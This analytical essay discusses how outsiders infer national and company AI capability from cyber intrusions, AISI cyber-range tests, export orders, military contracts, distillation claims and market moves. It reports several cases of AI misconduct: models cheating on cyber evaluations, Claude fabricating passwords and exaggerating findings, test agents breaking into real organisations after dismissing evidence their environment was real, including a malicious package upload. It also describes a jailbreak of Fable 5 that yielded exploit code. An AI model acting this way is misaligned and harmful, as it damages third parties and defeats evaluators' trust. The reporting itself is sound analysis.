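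Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The percentage is weaker evidence of AI capability than it seems, because software can do nearly all the work by sending thousands of requests, while a person who makes six decisions may supply most of the judgement.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and others pointed out that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that normally let defenders check for the same intruders. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the attack or its attribution to China, for which Anthropic gave little public evidence. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than ordinary users could. Some critics also saw the report as advertising for Claude.

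Anthropic said it had notified victims and worked with the authorities. The day after publication, it corrected the report's claim that Claude had sent thousands of requests per second. Claude had sent thousands in total, often several per second. In the original report, Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that didn't work.

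Later tests make the basic account more believable. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months after the campaign, completed on average half the steps of a simulated network attack by itself. So an earlier Claude model could plausibly have done most of the routine work while people chose the direction. The tests don't confirm that those people were working for the Chinese state.

### Users and developers

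If Anthropic was right, a Chinese group used an American model for spying. A Russian group attacking Ukraine used PROMPTSTEAL, which relied on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accessed through an American website. Google has caught Chinese and North Korean groups using Gemini. These cases show who used AI, but each model was developed in a different country from the group using it.

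Providers' reports can show little beyond misuse of their own models. Anthropic can see misuse of Claude and Google can see misuse of Gemini, but neither can see how a state uses a model on its own computers. However many reports there are of Chinese groups using American models, they would not rule out a secret Chinese model.

Sightings of Chinese state hacking groups using Claude might count slightly against China having a better model in secret, because a state with a better model would have less reason to let an American company watch its spies at work. Suppose there is an 80% chance of seeing at least one Chinese group use Claude if China has no better model, and a 50% chance if it has one. A sighting then lowers the probability of a secret Chinese model from 10% to about 6.5%. The second figure is as high as 50% because a state's hacking groups don't all get the same tools, and a contractor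 working for a provincial office may never have heard of the best model in Beijing.

### What would point to a state's own model

The clearest evidence would be a copy of an unknown model on a captured server, or a configuration file that named one. Without that, an analyst would have to find an operation beyond the ability of every model available at the time, including those with restricted access.

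It is difficult to infer a state's own AI capability from its cyber operations, because states can download good models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. AISI cautions that the result doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the later jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But a state that downloaded a model in mid-2026 could have run cyber operations at the level of the best closed models from around the start of the year, without a provider monitoring its use.

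Better tools and data can also make an ordinary model look like a new one. Google's May report describes attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that drew on more than 85,000 real software flaws collected by a Chinese website. Attackers who used it might show unusual skill at finding flaws even if the model had not improved.

A third possibility is that a state has stolen a frontier model. It could then carry out very advanced operations, which an analyst could mistake for the product of the state's own research. In February 2026, Google wrote in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups, though private organisations often tried to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

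A change in whose models a state uses might be more revealing. If a country's hacking groups disappeared from American providers' reports while their operations continued at the same pace, they might have switched to a model of their own. This reasoning resembles Flyorov's about the missing fission papers and has similar problems. The groups might instead have moved to an open-weight model or become better at hiding. Google has already found attackers using middlemen and automatically created accounts to get anonymous access to the best commercial models.

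### AISI's simulated networks

Tests can show what AI could do in a cyber operation before anyone catches a state using it that way. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can break into them without human help. The first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from initial exploration to full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

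| Results published | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
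| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In the May results, successes rose from three in ten attempts to six in ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), but with so few attempts the rise could easily be chance. The success on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*), is better evidence of improvement because no model had managed it before.

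Zero Energy was much harder. Earlier ranges had a weak path built in for the model to find, but this one had none and its security was stronger, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network.

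Real networks would be harder to hack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, but avoiding detection matters a great deal to a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success doesn't always show the skill the test was designed to measure.

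Tests on real products give a less sweeping result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. (The better result on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels are rough.)

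### How far public sightings trail the tests

AISI showed in April 2026 that a model could take over a weakly defended network by itself. Google reported the first fully automated attack in mid-November, about seven months later. The attack happened before the report, so part of the seven months is the time it took to detect and report the attack.

The two events are only roughly comparable, because AISI's models started with access to the network and had to take it over, while the system Google found specialised in gaining access. Another pair of events gives a longer interval. Google announced in November 2024 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The first criminal zero-day that Google attributed to AI came 18 months later, in May 2026.

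I would guess from these two pairs that public sightings trail tested capability by six to 18 months. Models improve a lot in that time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow almost threefold in seven months and about 14-fold in 18.

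The lag also weakens a sceptical argument about Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. The first few months after launch would be quiet anyway if attackers need time to adopt a model and investigators need more time to catch them. The public version of GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, and most attackers probably don't want a catastrophe. If the same lag applies to Zero Energy, the first public case of an AI breaking into a well-secured network by itself would come between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

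### Who reports, and on whom

Security firms investigate for clients who can pay. In a 2021 study, Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay examined 629 reports that commercial firms had published over about a decade. Only 82 of them (13%) discussed in any detail a targeted threat to civil society, such as activists and journalists. They concluded that commercial reporting systematically underrepresents these threats. If a state first tried out a new AI system on exiled dissidents, commercial reports could well miss it.

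The firms and AI companies that publish most English-language reports on state cyber operations are mostly American or from allied countries, and they rarely expose operations by their own governments. Their reports describe many Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean operations and hardly any American ones. A ranking of countries' AI capability by number of reports would therefore partly reflect which countries are adversaries of the United States and its allies.

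The operations that investigators catch are also likely to be the less careful ones. Otto notes that the AI attack tools Google found trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. A state with a much better model would probably save it for a few important targets and try to make each intrusion look ordinary. The intrusions might then stay hidden for longer than the 122-day median for espionage, and investigators might attribute them to a human team.

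States also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained features that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. In Google's November case, the attribution rested on Russian-language comments in the code, which are similarly easy to fake. Google did not name a group or state. The apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, and those targets fit criminals at least as well as a government.

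Investigators used to treat a very sophisticated attack as a sign of a state, because few others could afford the experts. AI weakens that inference, as *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) suggests.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026 several AI models accidentally broke into real organisations during tests. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in an assessment published in September that the models had dismissed evidence that their environment was real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also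 hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three.

In July, an OpenAI agent also broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Otto notes that the agent did not appear to be aiming at specific targets. AISI also had an accident during a routine cyber test, when its agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's follow-up in October examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install.

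A victim of one of these accidents would have seen a fast, skilful intruder with no obvious criminal motive. Before 2026, an experienced investigator could reasonably have suspected a state. The intrusion actually came from a badly configured test, so it was evidence about a frontier developer's model.

Investigators who find an unexplained AI-run intrusion therefore need to ask the frontier developers and their outside testers to check their logs. A match would identify the model and probably whoever was using it. A denial is less useful, because a developer may not have noticed the accident yet, or may be slow to admit it for fear of a lawsuit like the one California brought against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

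## What government decisions reveal about AI capability

Governments use AI secretly in cyber operations, but they also make decisions about it that become public. They restrict exports, stop researchers from travelling, buy equipment and accuse foreign companies of copying. Officials sometimes make these decisions after seeing models or intelligence reports that outsiders haven't. An analyst can therefore try to work back from a decision to what the officials believed, and then to what the models can do.

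American officials now learn a good deal about what AI models can do. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates models before the public can use them.

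Both steps of the inference can fail. Officials may restrict a company because they dislike it or want something in a trade negotiation, without believing anything unusual about its models. They can also be wrong about the models, especially when they have to decide within hours.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best recent test began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

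| Date | What the public learned | What an observer could reasonably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Officials see no urgent danger, or have not decided what to do about it |
| 12 June | The government restricts them | Officials fear what some users could do with the models |
| 13 June | An official says no other model passes the bar that Mythos set | Officials rank Anthropic first in dangerous cyber ability |
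| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request; officials let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Officials think a second company is near that level, and are less alarmed about the first |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day | Officials think better safeguards have dealt with the problem |

On 12 June the US government ordered the suspension of access to Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but Anthropic understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it ignores its safeguards. An observer who saw only the order might have guessed that the government had found a hidden ability in the model.

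The jailbreak came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but others can repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

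The evidence that prompted the order therefore showed nothing special about the model. Still, an observer who concluded that Anthropic had an exceptionally capable hacking model would have been right. AISI had reported in April that Mythos Preview, an earlier version, could take over a simulated company network, so anyone who had read that report learned little about capability from the June order.

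The timing also fits poorly with the idea that officials act on what they see early. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and government testers had spent time attacking Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the order came only after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak on a call about something else. They also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that is right, part of the government was already worried about the models, and the jailbreak gave it an opportunity to act.

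### Security fears or a grudge against Anthropic

Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In response, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and called the company a supply chain risk. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied that the dispute was connected to the June order. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

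Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. One told Axios, in *"They screwed us"* (2026), that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Another source said an "attitude fix" might settle the dispute. A few weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls after Anthropic gave Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. That threat concerned who was using the model, and officials could have made it without learning anything new about its capabilities.

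The limits on GPT-5.6 help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House than Anthropic was, and its chief executive sat next to President Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June. Nine days later, OpenAI announced that it would offer GPT-5.6 only to customers whose names it had shared with the government. If a grudge were the only reason for the June order, officials would have had no reason to hold back OpenAI too, unless they wanted to look even-handed after treating Anthropic so harshly.

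The government treated the two companies differently. Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its models, while OpenAI agreed to a short delay. Personal relations may explain the difference, but so may the fact that Fable 5 was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not.

The official had said on 13 June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so the OpenAI request suggested that officials put GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, near that level. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) supports this. On one test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But it could not build a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself, and OpenAI rated it below its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. Officials were right that Sol was a strong hacking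 model, though it never took over AISI's hardest simulated network, as GPT-6 Astra later did.

The order also named the developer, which most indirect evidence does not do. But the Commerce Department could not have made a Chinese company withdraw a model in the same way, so the restrictions on two American companies in June are almost no evidence about whether a Chinese company had a better model.

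### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans and say whom they had met. The authorities reportedly worried that travellers might reveal confidential information about the country's progress. Two weeks later, The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had surprised American investors in January, could not travel freely because the company's owner held their passports.

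The travel restrictions at DeepSeek may have had a purpose other than protecting a technical secret. The Journal reported that Beijing feared the United States might have executives arrested and use them in negotiations, as China believes happened when Canada detained Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in 2018. China also restricts travel by people who have no technical secrets. The Financial Times reported in October 2024 that local authorities were collecting schoolteachers' passports.

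Later releases support the less exciting explanations. DeepSeek did not take the overall lead from American developers in the year after the reports, and Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were still several months behind. The restrictions were good evidence that Beijing had come to value these researchers, but R1, which anyone could download, had already demonstrated their value.

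A government can impose a travel ban even on people who don't train frontier models. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Manus makes an AI agent that runs on other companies' models, and its founders mattered to China because of the sale.

### What the Chinese military buys

Armies have to tell suppliers what they want, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its unclassified requests and contracts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied these notices for several years. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy found 343 contracts for AI equipment in records from 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, software for analysing surveillance images and tools for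 predicting when equipment would break down.

In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk and two colleagues identified 97 AI chips in the PLA's public purchase records. American companies such as Nvidia and Intel had designed nearly all of them, and the researchers found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers. The PLA is preparing for a possible conflict with the United States and would presumably prefer not to depend on American chips, so its purchases suggest that Chinese ones were not yet good enough. Alternatively, the PLA may have bought Chinese chips through classified contracts, or as parts of larger systems whose notices didn't list them.

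A request for proposals is harder to interpret, because it is better evidence of what an army wants than of what it has. A unit that asks for software to pick out ships in satellite photographs probably lacks good software of that kind. It may also believe that somebody can supply it, but officers can be wrong about this, and suppliers encourage that belief.

Contract awards show who China's army thinks can do the work. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). Nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts were outside the traditional state defence sector. But the winners mainly sell finished systems, so the notices give little idea of which laboratory trains the best models.

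### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

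If the accusation is true, it suggests that Anthropic's models were ahead, because a developer with a better model of its own would have little reason to collect millions of answers from a worse one. It is especially telling that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The accusers have their own interests. American developers want investors to believe their lead is real, and officials who support export controls on chips can argue that Chinese progress depends on copying. Some of the traffic may have had other purposes, since developers routinely compare competitors' models with their own. DeepSeek, the most frequent target of public accusations, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. It has said it did not deliberately train R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, although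 the web pages it collected contained some.

Distillation also doesn't show how far behind the follower is. A developer might copy Claude's coding ability while doing better original work on making models cheap to run. And the accusation covers only models that outsiders can use, so it isn't evidence of what either country keeps secret.

### When officials say nothing

The White House finished a framework in the summer of 2026 for reviewing advanced AI models before release. On 4 August it went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials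 then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement in September.

A government's refusal to release documents is weak evidence that they describe an alarming capability, because governments routinely withhold papers about security and internal deliberations, just as they issue secrecy orders on patents. Suppose officials would refuse in 95% of cases if they knew of a hidden breakthrough and in 90% if they did not. A refusal would then raise the probability of a breakthrough from 10% to only about 10.5%.

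A government that refuses to release records can still reveal a few facts about them, because if it is sued for them, it has to list what it is withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one such list covers 60 pages and includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July. A document that short is unlikely to contain much technical detail about any particular model.

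People who had attended the meetings told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but leaves out open models. An open-weight breakthrough would not trigger a review, so an analyst shouldn't take the absence of a review as reassurance.

CAISI's silence looks more like the missing fission papers, because the centre used to publish. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's executive order. Because the pause applies to all developers, it gives no reason to suspect any particular model. A gap would have been worth investigating if CAISI had kept publishing on every developer except one.

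### How quickly governments react

| Decision | Starting point | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | The model's launch | None |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The models' release | 3 days |
| Reported travel advice to Chinese researchers | Release of DeepSeek R1 | About 6 weeks |
| CSET's study of PLA contracts from 2023 and 2024 | Publication of the award notices | 9 to 32 months |

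These intervals start from public events, so they understate the delay since the capability first existed. Anthropic had finished training the first Mythos model by 26 March, when a leak revealed it, and the export order came 11 weeks later, which is still quick. An emergency order can be fast because it needs only a few frightened officials and a law they can interpret broadly enough to cover the case, but this also makes it more likely to rest on a mistake.

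Military purchases take a long time because a unit has to decide what it needs, find the money and choose a supplier. The US defence department starts planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money. A large new AI programme in the 2027 budget may therefore reflect what officials thought of the models available in 2024 or 2025, unless somebody added it late.

Tenders appear sooner for software that anyone can download, because a military unit can try it for free before asking for money. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, all within about nine months of R1's release. Tenders would be much slower to reflect a model that its developer had kept secret, because most of the officers who write them would not know it existed.

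## Combining signals that share causes and can be manipulated

In early 2025, several signs of a Chinese AI breakthrough all followed the release of one model, DeepSeek's R1: DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart, Nvidia's shares lost 17% in one trading day, and Chinese authorities were reportedly telling leading researchers to avoid the United States. Together, these signs gave an analyst much less evidence than three independent ones would have.

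### When likelihood ratios multiply

Suppose the prior probability of a breakthrough is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and three signals appear, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signals are independent, the ratios multiply to 27 and the odds become 27 to 9, a probability of 75%.

Now suppose all three signals have a single cause, a wave of publicity. The wave occurs in 60% of cases with a breakthrough and 20% of cases without one, and it always moves share prices, pushes an app up the charts and prompts officials to react. Once the analyst sees one signal, the other two are certain, so they add no evidence. The combined ratio is still 3, and the probability of a breakthrough is only 25%.

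Most real cases fall in between. The general rule is to multiply the first signal's ratio by the second's ratio given the first, and then by the third's given both. If, once the first signal has appeared, the second is 1.2 times as likely with a breakthrough as without one, and the third is 1.1 times as likely once both have appeared, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 4.

| How the signals are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a breakthrough |
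|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27 | 75% |
| Mostly one cause | 4 | 31% |
| Entirely one cause | 3 | 25% |

Signals can count as independent here even if they tend to appear together because a real breakthrough causes them all. The multiplication fails when they share another cause, such as a newspaper story, that can produce them all without a breakthrough.

### Campbell and Fiske's remedy

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske worked on the problem of measures that agree because they share a cause. Two questionnaires about the same trait, for example, may agree only because some people say yes to everything. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait should agree across methods, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits that share a method.

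In an invented example that applies this to AI, an analyst wants to know the capability and computing power of 20 developers. For each, the analyst has the company's own claim and an outside measurement.

| Pair of measures | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed capability and independently tested capability | The thing measured | 0.35 |
| Claimed computing and computing estimated from satellite images | The thing measured | 0.40 |
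| Claimed capability and claimed computing | The method | 0.75 |
| Tested capability and estimated computing | Neither | 0.30 |

In the outside measurements, capability and computing are only modestly correlated. The companies' claims correlate strongly with each other and poorly with the outside measurements, so they probably reflect how much each company boasts. Adding a third claim would not help. When Campbell and Fiske examined published psychological tests in this way, many did badly.

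The remedy is to combine methods that go wrong for different reasons. A satellite analyst may mistake a condenser for a cooling tower, while a patent count may jump because a founder starts a filing campaign. Both errors would point to the same company only by coincidence. But app rankings, press coverage and share prices can all be wrong together, because users, journalists and investors read the same news.

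### DeepSeek before the market fall

DeepSeek's rise surprised many people, which makes it a useful test of what the records could have shown in advance.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer completes a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips |
| May 2023 | High-Flyer spins off DeepSeek |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 and charges so little for it that Chinese rivals cut their prices |
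| November 2024 | It previews a reasoning model, R1-Lite |
| December 2024 | It releases V3, with a report on the cost of training |
| 20 January 2025 | It releases R1 |
| 24–27 January 2025 | Nvidia loses about $590 billion in market value |

**Patents** gave almost no warning of the efficient engineering at DeepSeek that later surprised investors. *Is DeepSeek's intellectual property protection sufficient to counter potential risks?*, by the patent lawyer Dongguo Liang (2025), found no applications under DeepSeek's main company by February 2025. Related companies had filed 19 since 2019, on subjects such as managing training across a cluster and moving data. These filings hinted at the efficient engineering, but they were easy to miss among the more than 90,000 generative AI patents worldwide by then, and DeepSeek had not patented its most important methods.

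**Computing** was a better clue. High-Flyer's first cluster cost 200 million yuan and its second 1 billion, according to ThePrint, which drew on the company's website and WeChat posts. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* notes that High-Flyer bought 10,000 chips before American export controls. In May 2023 a Chinese interviewer counted no more than five companies in the country with over 10,000 such chips (translated in DarkWaves' *The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023). The list of companies where a Chinese breakthrough could happen was therefore short, and it included High-Flyer, a hedge fund.

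**Releases and prices** drew specialists' attention to DeepSeek. In May 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 372*, that DeepSeek's V2 was "a really good model" and much more efficient than others of its kind. He inferred from the technical paper that DeepSeek's team understood training infrastructure deeply. V2 cost about one seventieth as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo. A low price can reflect a subsidy, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company still made a small profit. On 27 November, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translated an interview with Liang, called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

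**Independent scores** showed China catching up, but for most of 2024 they put other Chinese companies ahead of DeepSeek. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) lists the top American and Chinese models each month on Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site now called LM Arena. From January to November 2024, the best Chinese model came from the start-up 01.AI in seven months and from Alibaba in four. DeepSeek first led in December, with V3.

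**State activity** was ambiguous. Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting with China's premier in January 2025, but by then V3 was already public.

**Market prices** barely reacted to V3, although the cost claim that later frightened investors was already public. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure excludes earlier research, failed experiments and the cost of owning the cluster. The model's quality could also be measured in December. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives V3 94.1 points and GPT-4o 95.5 on a later composite of four benchmarks.

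Investors took about a month to react to the cost of V3 and several days to react to R1. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) finds the same delay in public attention. Machine-learning specialists noticed R1 at once, while wider interest peaked on 27 January. Some well-informed people had also been slow to notice Chinese progress. RADII's *Underdog Chinese AI DeepSeek Shakes Up the Tech World* reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put the American lead at two to three years in May 2024 but admitted by November that he was shocked.

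Investors then drew a doubtful conclusion from good evidence. They reasoned that if a strong model was so cheap to train, developers would need fewer chips. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) points out that demand for AI chips did not decline over the next 18 months.

Taboga compares the episode with Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, so the index alone would have given an analyst the same signal, but individual shares moved very differently. In July, Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax lost 35.1% and 17.1%. Kimi K3 was not unusually cheap, and investors seem to have treated it as a new competitor to those two companies. Other news, including company results, also came out in both periods, so it is impossible to say how much of the movement the models caused.

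### Hindsight

After the fall, it was easy to find earlier signs. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told a congressional hearing that DeepSeek "did not come out of nowhere", citing High-Flyer's computers and staff. That is true, but explaining one success afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it from the same facts.

Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* lists government recognition among the early indicators, such as the official label "high-tech enterprise", which a High-Flyer company held in 2020 and 2023. A note at the end of the article reports that 13,191 companies in Zhejiang province received the label in 2023. If exactly one of them was going to cause a market fall, a random pick among them had a 1 in 13,191 chance of finding it.

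The computing clue does better on the same test. A list of five companies that includes the right one has a precision of 20%, which is useful for deciding whose papers to read. An analyst following the Arena ranking would have focused on 01.AI or Alibaba for most of 2024. Measuring Clark's record would require counting all the other models he praised, however impressive his praise for V2 looks.

DeepSeek is also an easy case because it published its models and methods. The people who noticed it early did so mainly by reading its papers and trying its models, which are direct evidence. If DeepSeek had kept V2 and V3 secret, the only evidence would have been a large cluster, a few obscure patents and some job advertisements.

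### Current developers compared

The table below sets four measures side by side. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| Developer | AI patent applications, 2025 | Computing | Revenue | Best model's rank on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Over $65 billion a year by August 2026 | Top two |
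| OpenAI | 35 | Spending growing about threefold a year | Long-run growth of three- to fourfold a year | Top two |
| Google | 1,672 | Parent company planned up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026 | AI income hard to separate | Below third |
| xAI | None found | Its owner, SpaceX, has the world's largest known AI data centre | – | Below third |
| Moonshot | – | Paused new subscriptions in July 2026 for lack of capacity | – | Third |

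The index combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Taboga gives the July ranking. The revenue estimate for Anthropic comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who say Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly until open-weight models improved.

Revenue and capability scores agree most closely, since both put Anthropic and OpenAI in front. Todd argues that revenue is harder to game than a test, which makes the two measures partly independent. But customers also read rankings, so a misleading score can bring in some revenue.

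Patents give nearly the opposite order. Google filed about 48 times as many applications as OpenAI and over 200 times as many as Anthropic. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* reports 546 generative AI patent families for Adobe and 497 for Nvidia, but those counts don't show that either company is far ahead of OpenAI at building language models. Computing power separates companies that could train a frontier model from those that couldn't, but Google and SpaceX had enormous computing resources in July and neither had the top model.

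Even the agreement on first place is temporary, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a new benchmark index by the end of October. The capability column also covers only released models, so it cannot show who has the best unreleased model.

### Indexes of national standing

Several organisations combine such measures to rank countries. In *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*, RAND's Jon Schmid instead calculates four separate, unweighted metrics and deliberately does not combine them into a single score. His worked example covers AI in 2017 and 2018.

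| Metric | How it is calculated | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact publications | Papers in the most-cited tenth worldwide | 2,005 | 1,033 |
| Network density | Collaborations between organisations, as a share of those possible | 0.027% | 0.017% |
| Quality-adjusted patents | Patents, scaled by how many countries their owners file in | 5,091 | 14,875 |
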